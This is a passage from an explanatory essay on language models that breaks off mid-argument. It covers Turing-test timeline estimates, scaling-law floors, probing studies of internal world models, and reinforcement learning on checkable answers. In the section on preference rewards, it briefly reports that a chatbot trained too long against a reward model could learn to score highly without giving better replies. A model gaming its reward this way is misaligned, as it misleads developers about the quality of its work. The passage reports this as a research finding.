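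Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, got a lower figure from *Human or Not?*, an online game of two-minute chats. Players were right 60% to 70% of the time after reading about 30 to 50 tokens, which implies they gained 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. Liu estimated from GPT-4's reported training compute that an ideal judge would gain 0.14 nats per token, so s would be between 5 and 14. This is a rough guess because the game used several different models and the scaling law may not apply to GPT-4.

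Under the published constants, a hundredfold increase in computing power only doubles the length of text over which a model escapes detection. Liu calculated that, with s = 10 and odds of 10 to 1, GPT-4 would escape detection for about 150 words. To do so for a 4,000-word scientific paper, a model would need two billion times as much computing power as GPT-4, which would cost about 200 years of world economic output. Liu concluded that the first artificial general intelligence would not be just a scaled-up GPT.

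Epoch AI reached much earlier dates by also projecting growth in spending, better chips and more efficient algorithms. It used a model to estimate when developers could afford a system whose scientific papers would pass for human work, and treated that date as the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the original May 2023 settings gave a median date of 2036. After several revisions, including faster assumed growth in investment and a downward adjustment because the method gives an upper limit, the median was 2029, with a 57% chance by 2030. Epoch AI presented these numbers as an extrapolation of trends, not as its overall view. When estimates from superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, replaced some of the inputs, the model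 gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters themselves gave only 3.75% when asked directly. For a separate group of experts, the two figures were 65% and 16%.

As of December 2026, the median date is still in the future, but the Direct Approach's model of the judge has already proved wrong. A slow judge still moves toward the right answer on average, so the machine's win rate can approach 50% but not exceed it, however large s is. Yet interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of short games, so they must have been taking signs of a machine for signs of a person. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* had suggested that judges might make this kind of error as well as being slow. If judges misread the differences, a machine can pass a short test even when its divergence is large.

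Developers also did not wait for the loss to fall to the level the method required. They made systems more capable through post-training and other means. This is compatible with an upper limit, but it makes the limit less useful for predicting dates.

### Is the floor really the entropy of text?

Hoffmann and colleagues write that E "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". Strictly, it is the loss predicted by extending a fitted curve to infinite model size and infinite data, so it depends on the texts and the formula used. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to results from another web corpus and got 1.87. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) compares the standard law with another called Farseer, which gives a minimum loss close to zero where the standard law gives a large one.

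English may not have a fixed entropy. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured how well four open models predicted each character of ordinary web text as they were given more of the preceding text. The predictions were still improving at around 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off, although in poetry they did seem to level off. So the minimum possible prediction error is lower for a model that can read a long conversation than for one that sees only a paragraph.

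Extending the curve is risky in any case. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the standard formula predicts large models' losses less accurately the further it extrapolates. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for alternative constants that fitted four published sets of training runs at least as well as the constants found by the usual method. Depending on the set, equally good fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in their estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss.

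The law was originally meant to find the best model size for a given amount of compute. E doesn't affect that result because it is a constant, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that it drops out when the loss is differentiated to find the minimum. But detection depends on the small difference between L and E, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) points out that a accurate enough estimate of E is often unavailable.

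A defender can reply, correctly in principle, that this is a problem of measurement and that the sequential test works whatever the true entropy is. Better models also narrow the range, because the entropy can't be higher than the lowest loss anyone has achieved. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), the best of the publicly released base models, Kimi-K2-Base, has a loss of 0.638 bits per byte with short contexts, against an extrapolated floor of 0.593. With that gap, an ideal judge would need about 98 bytes, or fewer than 20 English words, to gather the 4.3 bits needed for odds of 20 to 1. But the paper also tries 0.638 itself as the floor, in which case the judge would never reach a verdict, so the range is still far too wide to predict how long a model would last.

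### Reading the machine's text

Loss is an average over text that people wrote, so it measures KL(h‖m). The evidence a judge gets from reading the machine's answers averages KL(m‖h), which can be very different. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) gives an extreme case, originally about images, of a machine that uses an excellent model 1% of the time and produces pure noise the other 99%. The machine still gives any human text at least a hundredth of the probability that the excellent model does, so its total loss is higher by at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats. Over 1,000 tokens, that is less than 0.005 nats per token. A judge would catch this machine in the first line 99 times out of 100, even though dividing 3.0 by the increase per token suggests that it would last about 650 tokens.

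Liu answers that the two divergences are nearly equal when the machine is close to the human, as they were in the breakfast example. That is reasonable for a model whose errors are small everywhere, but a low loss doesn't guarantee this. During training, the model always continues a person's text, but in a game it has to continue its own, so its errors can compound. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found that leading models of the time, despite their low losses, wrote text that became markedly more random as it went on.

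The formula is also inaccurate when errors are rare but glaring. Suppose a machine writes exactly like a person except that, once in 10,000 tokens, it produces something a person would be a thousand times less likely to write. Its divergence is about 0.0006 nats per token, so the formula gives about 5,000 tokens for odds of 20 to 1. But the judge learns almost nothing until the first such error, which takes 10,000 tokens on average, and is then nearly certain that the writer is a machine.

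### Models already predict better than people

Machines have long predicted text better than people do, so matching human skill at prediction is not enough to pass the Turing test. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), 60 people guessed each next token in passages from the web. They made 18,530 guesses and averaged 29% correct, against 56% for GPT-3. Even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice hardly helped, as the seven people who made more than 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%.

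Part of the gap comes from the odd way models split text into tokens, and it narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words. In a second experiment, 54 people saw a passage with two possible next tokens, one real and one generated by a small model, GPT-2, and said how likely each was. They again did worse than small models. But some found the scoring confusing, and people who are bad at expressing their beliefs as numbers score worse under this method.

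None of these small models could have passed a serious Turing test. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a predictor has to assign good probabilities to every plausible continuation, including names and facts that few people know, while a writer only has to find one sensible continuation. Human-level prediction therefore can't be the threshold for passing. This doesn't refute the Direct Approach, which compares the machine with people as sources of text. A person's own writing has zero divergence from human writing, however badly that person predicts what others will write.

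The experiments also count against Mahoney's assumption that people implicitly know the probabilities of text and notice any departure from them. A judge who ranks the right token first only 29% of the time can hardly tell whether a machine uses a word 10% too often, so real judges probably need far more text than an ideal judge would to detect the machine.

### What post-training does to the calculation

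The scaling law describes base models, but people usually play against chatbots. Reinforcement learning moves a chatbot away from the probabilities it learned from its training texts, so its loss on ordinary web pages usually rises, even as it gets better at conversation. We can't tell from the higher loss whether the chatbot has become easier to catch. Training it to be polite, tidy and open about being an AI makes it easier to catch, but training it to keep track of what it has said may make it harder.

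The sequential test still applies, because it works for any two sources of text. But the divergence now has to be estimated from transcripts of the games, because it can't be calculated from a base model's loss. It also changes with the instructions. A judge can identify a network from its first reply when it is prompted to be a helpful assistant, but take much longer to identify the same network when it is prompted to play a bored student who types in lower case.

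## What a network learns about the world by predicting text

You need a model's probabilities to estimate how long it can escape detection, but you don't need to know how it arrived at them. That process matters when an interrogator describes a situation that nobody has written about, because the model can't then rely on familiar phrases. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that a network can predict text well only if it learns about the world that produced the text. In a 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, he gave the example of a detective story in which the detective gathers everyone at the end of a complicated plot and announces the culprit's name. To predict that name, the network has to work out who committed the crime.

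This argument is convincing for a perfect predictor, but training rewards a real network very little for solving crimes. Suppose a novel has 130,000 tokens and six equally likely suspects. A network that gives each suspect equal probability has a loss of log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, at the culprit's name, so solving the mystery would lower its average loss on the novel by only 0.00002 bits per token. It could also get part of that reduction without following the plot, for instance by favouring whoever seemed most harmless in the early chapters. We can't tell from a low loss whether a network has learned to solve mysteries or to recognise the habits of mystery writers.

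### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They define meaning as the link between the words, which they call "form", and what a speaker intends to convey, which usually concerns something outside language. In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It is brilliant at statistics but has never seen the things the islanders discuss. After listening for a long time, it cuts the cable and answers one islander in the other's place. It manages small talk well. Then a bear attacks the islander, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them, and the octopus has nothing useful to suggest.

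Bender and Koller describe this as a weak form of the Turing test, since the islander has no reason to suspect an impostor. But the octopus fails partly because it has only heard two people chatting. A language model's training text includes accounts of bear attacks and instructions for making spears, and a current chatbot will readily suggest a way to use the sticks. Bender and Koller could answer that the chatbot is still only rearranging form. Even if they are right, the islander would not notice, so the Turing test depends on which questions a system can't answer from text.

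There is also a mathematical reply. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, as "Ann has a black dog" entails "Ann has a dog". Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that the probabilities of an ideal language model reveal which sentences entail which, provided that the writers of its training text told the truth and avoided saying things that added nothing. If x entails y, a writer who has just written x gains nothing by adding y, just as a writer who has written y gains nothing by repeating it. In their model of a writer, x entails y exactly when

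p(xy) / p(x, end) = p(yy) / p(y, end)

where p(x, end) is the probability that the writer stops after x. If y adds information, the left side is larger. Anyone who has the probabilities can check this without knowing what a dog is.

The proof assumes that writers avoid redundancy, but real writers often don't. Merrill and other colleagues tried a similar test on real models in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024). The test identified entailments well above chance, but in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts, probably because people often explain or restate what they have just said. Entailment is also a relation between sentences, so even a perfect test would not connect the word "dog" to an animal. Still, the proof shows that form can carry a good deal of information about meaning.

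### A board game without a board

Researchers can test Sutskever's claim more directly by using text whose source they understand completely. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used transcripts of Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any enemy discs they trap in a line. They trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, with no rules and no picture of the board. After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. The model can't have done this by memorising games. The researchers trained another copy without any of the games that begin with one particular opening move, which excluded a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

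They then looked for the board with a probe, a small program that learns to work out some fact from a network's activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. To build one, you run many games through the network and save the activations after each move, along with the true contents of every square. You train the probe on most of these pairs and test it on the rest. At the best layer of the Othello network, the probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, while the same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network. The untrained network is a check on the probe, because a powerful probe might reconstruct the board by itself from a record of the moves.

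An accurate probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it. A network's activations might reveal how many letters a word has, for example, even if no later step depends on the number. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes to match. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe reported that one disc had changed colour, and then let the network finish its calculation. Over 1,000 positions, the network's predictions averaged 0.12 errors against the legal moves on the altered board. Predictions that ignored the change would have averaged 2.68. The method worked at least as well on boards that no legal game could produce.

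Li and colleagues needed a small neural network as their probe, because a weighted sum of the activations got more than 20% of squares wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a weighted sum is enough if it distinguishes the current player's discs from the opponent's, rather than black from white as the first probes did. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, on the game. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, using a method that needs no labelled examples.

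### Maps and timelines

Othello is far simpler than the real world, and its transcripts contain only moves. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for representations of place and time in Llama-2, a family of models that Meta had trained on ordinary text. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the models and trained probes to predict latitude and longitude. They scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. With the largest model, the probe scored 0.91 on places it had not seen in training. A similar probe for the year historical figures died scored 0.84, but one for locations within New York City scored only 0.36.

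Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the geography could be in the probe instead of the model. Suppose the model had one activation for "in Norway", another for "in Kenya" and so on for every country, but no other information about location. A probe could learn each country's latitude and longitude and still produce a decent map of the world. To test this, they trained probes with a whole country left out. These probes tended to place the missing country in the right direction but not at the right spot. Leaving the country out raised the largest model's error from 0.07 to 0.16, on a measure where random guessing scores 0.5. They call this weak evidence that the model itself represents location.

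Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran the same test on static word vectors, which are much simpler than a language model. Each word has one fixed list of numbers, computed from which words tend to appear near it. These vectors predicted the coordinates of the same places with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, and the years of death with 0.42 to 0.57. Llama-2's advantage came mostly from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. All the methods did poorly at ordering places within a country or people within a century. Vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which are separate for people who share a name, did as well as the smallest Llama-2 model on years of death.

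In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026), there is an explanation of why such simple methods work so well. Suppose that how often two months appear near each other in text depends only on the number of months between them. In a table of these frequencies, each row is then the row above shifted along by one place, and mathematicians have long known that such a table breaks down into sine and cosine waves. The longest waves give month number t the position

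(cos 30t°, sin 30t°)

which arranges the months in a circle, with December next to January. The same reasoning turns years into a curved line and places into a map, and Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in large language models. The circle even survived when they deleted every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words also vary with the seasons. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other kinds of symmetry and derives the circle of fifths from the way chords occur together in music.

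People mention neighbouring towns together because the towns are close, so a network that picks up this pattern has still learned some geography. But a successful probe is weak evidence that a network has learned anything beyond word associations, so we need experiments that change the activations. When Gurnee and Tegmark held a single neuron in Llama-2 at different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a song, film or book came out. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers pushed a model's activations for a city away from the city's real coordinates, and the model got worse at naming the city's country. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Bolivar Moya and colleagues, 2025), researchers shifted an object's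 position inside the model, and the model's answer about where the object lay changed accordingly. So models do use spatial information, but these experiments concern countries, decades and simple directions, which is about as much detail as Barenholtz found in word vectors.

### Taxi routes

A network can predict very well and still have a poor model of what it is predicting. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that keeps no record of the board and picks a column at random still makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, because the columns are rarely full.

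They then trained networks to predict the next turn of taxi rides around Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections in their data. Each ride was written as a starting point and a destination, followed by turns such as "north" or "southeast". The network trained on shortest routes proposed legal turns almost 100% of the time, and 97% of its routes between new pairs of points were the shortest possible. But two routes that reach the same corner, on the way to the same destination, should allow the same onward journeys, and the network's predictions reflected this in only 10% of the cases they sampled. When they replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it rated least likely, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. Replacing 10% of turns reduced the share to 6%. A map drawn from the routes of another network, trained on random walks, had streets running in impossible directions and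 passing over other streets.

Vafa and colleagues found similar gaps in commercial language models of the time. They gave GPT-4 puzzles about how three people were seated, and it solved every one in which the clues settled the answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it often gave inconsistent answers about what could still be true.

Later research has overturned part of the taxi result. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the network trained on random walks and found an accurate map inside it. Probes could identify almost every intersection and most of the streets between them. When they edited the network's internal representation of its location, it usually chose the turn that led to the destination from the new location. The network also had what they call a goal compass, a set of activations that encode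 the direction of the destination.

The network was making mistakes about its position. It stored thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activation, which works while the signal for the current location is strong. When a ride had gone on for a long time but was still far from its destination, which hardly ever happened in training, the signal weakened and the pattern for a different intersection could take over. When Beckmann and colleagues kept adding the correct signal, the share of rides that succeeded despite detours rose from 63% to 72%.

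But networks trained on shortest routes did have poor maps. In the table, an intersection counted only if a probe was right at least 90% of the time, and detours replaced up to three-quarters of the turns.

| Training routes | Intersections identified | Streets identified | Rides that succeeded despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with varying traffic | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
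| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

The last two networks were the same size, but the random walks supplied nearly three times as much training data and also covered the city differently. A network can predict most of a shortest route by continuing roughly toward the destination, so losing track of the exact corner seldom causes errors, whereas on a random walk it causes them constantly. Othello shows the same pattern. Vafa and colleagues found that a model trained on 20 million random games handled unexpected moves almost perfectly, while one trained on about 112,000 championship games failed immediately.

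Changing the training goal can help too. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025), the network has to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. Beckmann and colleagues could identify 95% of streets in a network trained this way on random walks, compared with 82% in one of the same size that predicted only tokens.

### Orbits

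Even with plenty of varied data, a network may settle on a different description of the world from the one its makers hoped for. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets circling a sun. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then gave it some further training to output the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law says is

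F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A program searched for the formula that best matched the network's answers. On five samples of solar systems it found five different formulas, all of them wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't involve distance at all. When the researchers did the same with a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

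Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the tokens. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, without any indication that token 3,500 lies next to token 3,501, and it had only partly learned their order. They therefore represented the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

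What the new networks learned depended on how many earlier positions they were given. With 100 positions, a probe could recover the shape of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. With two positions, the probe for the force scored 0.999 and the probe for the ellipse did worse. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse reliably, but they are enough to calculate the next position from Newton's law. The network given 100 positions had learned to describe orbits as ellipses, as Johannes Kepler did in the 17th century, decades before Newton explained them.

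Fitting an ellipse also gave better predictions, because a curve through many points evens out the noise. So training on prediction alone favoured the ellipse, and the force emerged clearly only when the researchers removed the data needed to fit one. Liu and colleagues used a simpler simulation than Vafa's and tested their networks only with probes, so we don't know whether the two-position network could apply Newton's law to a new task.

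### Common answers and rare ones

Language models have a similar bias toward what is common in their training text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argued that this should affect even tasks with a single right answer, such as decoding a message in which each letter has moved 13 places along the alphabet. A predictor combines two things:

P(answer | coded message) ∝ P(coded message | answer) × P(answer)

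Suppose the right answer is an odd string of words, and the network's rough decoding of the letters favours it by 20 to 1 over a similar-looking ordinary sentence. If the ordinary sentence is 100 times more common in text, the network favours the wrong answer by 5 to 1. An exact decoder would avoid this error, because the letters would rule out every other answer.

GPT-4 behaved as this predicts. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), it decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1, which had extra training by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, did much better but still ranged from 92% on the most likely answers to 47% on the least likely. These models are old,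 so their scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. People also find it easier to decode a message that makes sense, but a person working through the alphabet letter by letter would have much less trouble with the unlikely ones than these models did.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence of the same kind. The researchers gave models new meanings and patterns in the prompt. Open models often encoded these correctly in their activations but failed to apply them, and in early 2026 even the best commercial reasoning models could not apply them reliably. An interrogator could exploit this by inventing a small game and asking the witness to play it.

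Prediction reliably teaches a network whatever affects a large share of its predictions, including which moves are legal in a game, which words belong together and roughly where places are. It much less reliably teaches things that seldom affect the next token, such as the exact corner a taxi has reached after a dozen detours. A network can also miss an underlying law if some other description predicts just as well. What it learns depends heavily on the training text, because it is more likely to learn a fact or skill that it needs in many contexts. For example, a detective story names its culprit only once or twice, but keeping track of who knows what improves predictions throughout almost every novel.

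## From text completion to reasoning and action

A base model may have learned the answer to a question and still not give it, because it has only been trained to continue documents. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave base models maths problems without worked examples. Many of the replies were badly formatted or made no sense, but when sampled enough times, the models also produced clear and correct solutions.

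People who use base models therefore write a document that an answer would naturally follow. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, put eight solved problems before the one they wanted solved. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used a short introduction about a user and an assistant who thinks before answering, followed by the user's question and a label marking the start of the assistant's reply. The model then continues with whatever such an assistant would probably write.

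### Training on example dialogues

Dialogue training makes answering questions the model's default behaviour. Developers collect prompts with good replies and continue training the model to predict the replies, usually keeping the same cross-entropy loss and changing only the text. In these examples, a helpful answer always follows a question, so the model soon assigns nearly all its probability to answering.

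Written examples can't cover everything people want from a chatbot, so developers usually add a stage based on preferences. A person or a language model compares pairs of replies, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which reply will be preferred. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot toward replies that the reward model scores highly. DeepSeek trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs, which another of its language models had compared. It used preference rewards in only the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because with more steps of this kind the chatbot could learn to get high scores without giving better replies.

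### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, developers can do without a reward model, because a simple program can compare a final answer with the known one or run some code against tests. DeepSeek's method is called group relative policy optimization. The model first writes a group of attempts at the same problem, 16 in DeepSeek's case. The checking program gives each attempt a reward r, say 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then compares each reward with the group's average:

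A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Finally, it adjusts the network to make the tokens in attempts with a positive A more likely and those in attempts with a negative A less likely.

| Right answers out of 16 | Average reward | A for a right answer | A for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 15 | 0.94 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

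A rare success gets a large boost. If all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

All the tokens in an attempt share its score, so training rewards a mistaken step if the attempt later recovers and reaches the right answer. But over many problems, useful steps appear more often in correct attempts than in incorrect ones, so training makes them more likely. The training program also limits how much the probabilities can change in one update and applies a small penalty for diverging from a recent copy of the model.

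Guo and colleagues applied this directly to a base model, with no example dialogues, producing DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among 16 attempts raised this to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor. The attempts grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although the reward depended only on the final answer and the layout.

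R1-Zero was poor at conversation. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, which would quickly reveal that it was a machine in a Turing test. It scored only 46.6% on IF-Eval, which tests how well a model follows instructions. Another version, trained on a few thousand conversational examples of reasoning, scored 71.7% on IF-Eval but only 59.0% on the AIME. DeepSeek then alternated between training on examples and reinforcement learning, and the finished R1 scored 83.3% on IF-Eval and 79.8% on the AIME.

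### Why the model needs a good start

Reinforcement learning of this kind can only reward what the model already does occasionally. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a base model succeeds 1% of the time, a group of 64 attempts has about a 47% chance of including at least one success. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, the chance is about 0.006%, and training would go through about 15,600 groups, on average, to find one with a success to reinforce.

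An untrained network is far worse off. With a vocabulary of 50,000 equally likely tokens, its chance of writing a particular ten-token sentence is about 1 in 10⁴⁷. Turing saw the same problem with a child who had to discover a poem by guessing. Learning from random attempts is easier in games, since even two players who move at random will finish a game of Go, and one of them will win. A program can therefore learn Go from nothing by playing against itself, but it couldn't learn to prove theorems in English that way.

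Text prediction tends to leave good answers within reach, and Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, explain why. They define a quantity called the coverage profile:

Cov(N) = the probability that p_data(response) / p_model(response) ≥ N

where the response comes from the training data. It is the share of responses that the model underrates by a factor of N or more. When the share is small, sampling about N responses and keeping the best one works nearly as well as the data allows. They proved that next-token training lowers this share, and that the share can become small even when the divergence over a whole response is large because the response is long. However, the theory assumes that the training data already gives good answers a reasonable probability. It doesn't promise anything for a problem unlike those people have written about.

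*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested the need for a good start on three small language models. The task was to transform a string of five digits using two operations. One moves the first digit to the end, so 48213 becomes 82134, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, so 48213 becomes 78213. Qu trained the models on each operation separately until they performed both almost perfectly, then asked for sequences of two to four operations that mixed them. No model solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts at each.

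Two of the models still scored zero after reinforcement learning, but the third, Gemma-3-1B, rose to 48%. According to the training logs, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning, and those few successes were apparently enough for it to learn from. Examples helped the other two models. After only 100 examples of mixed sequences, Qwen3-1.7B solved 6% of the test problems on the first attempt, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45%. So a model with every skill a task needs can still gain nothing from reinforcement learning if it never happens to combine them.

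### Does the training add ability?

Reinforcement learning may add no ability of its own if it can only reward what the model already does. Yue and colleagues tested this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for a large k shows what the model can do given many tries. The invented example below uses two problems.

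| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 5% | 17.5% | 99.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much more accurate, but it can no longer solve problem B at all.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, using models of up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems when k was small, but the base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On one set of maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. The problems that a trained model could solve were nearly a subset of those its base model could solve. The base model also assigned quite high probabilities to the trained model's solutions.

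A base model might get a right answer by luck if it has enough tries, so the researchers read its solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved. For 24 out of 25 problems, at least one solution had correct reasoning. They also tested distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger model. Distillation raised pass@k at every k, so by their measure, more text prediction on better text added ability.

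Supporters of reinforcement learning replied that it needs longer runs and harder tasks. Nvidia's ProRL project trained a model for much longer than usual, and according to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), the longer training extended what the model could do on puzzles where the base model was weak. The same paper describes a family of artificial puzzles built to require unfamiliar strategies, which a model learned to solve completely after reinforcement learning in stages. These puzzles are very different from ordinary mathematics, but the model's success on them is evidence against the view that the base model sets a fixed limit.

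Base models also differ in how much they gain from reinforcement learning. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, compared two models of the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Qwen improved dramatically and Llama did not. Before this training, Qwen was already much more likely to check its work, backtrack after a mistake, set itself subgoals and reason backwards from the target. Qu reports that further training on text rich in these habits got a stalled model improving again.

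R1-Zero may have had a similar advantage. Guo and colleagues described an "aha moment" during training, when the model began writing "wait" far more often and reconsidering its work. But Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that the base model already produced such moments before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model's training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and so plenty of written reasoning.

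Newer experiments suggest that pass@k can hide what a model has gained. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, so the total it could solve fell. They attribute this loss to repeated training on problems the model can already solve. A problem with one success in eight attempts has an estimated pass@256 of almost 100%, so more practice can't raise it and only narrows the range of solutions the model tries. On two sets of hard problems, extending training from 5 passes through the data to 20 raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

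They then trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on the hard sets. This works because they gave wrong answers a reward of −1 without subtracting the group average, so the model could learn to avoid those answers even when every attempt had failed. A refined version of the method raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of only three of the competition's 30 problems.

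Bansal and colleagues blame the narrowing on example training. They trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens and tried reinforcement learning at many points during training. After 4 billion tokens of text, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on grade-school maths from about 2% to about 18%, although some runs at this early stage failed. It improved both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a base model, and pass@32 fell only when example training came first. Example training can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also used base models without it for their maths experiments, and they measured pass@k well beyond 32.

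Some researchers still argue for a fixed limit. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tracked a small model through 13 stages of reinforcement learning. Its first-try accuracy on grade-school maths rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but it got no better at representing planted reasoning mistakes internally. They conclude that the training only makes the model use its best reasoning more often. Yet its pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, which is a small gain in ability by Yue's measure. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that most of the internal features linked to reasoning existed in the base model and grew stronger, but 13 were undetectable early in the training and clear by the end.

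Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes a "multiplicative barrier", in which the chance of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. Suppose a proof takes 30 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. Its chance of finishing is 0.7³⁰, or about 1 in 44,000. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, that chance rises to about 21%. The base model could already do each step, but in practice nobody could have used it to get the proof. For general intelligence, this practical difference matters more than whether we call the ability new.

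### Do errors compound?

The same multiplication is the basis of a well-known argument against language models. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, contends that they are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. On a slide quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he supposes that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

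P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

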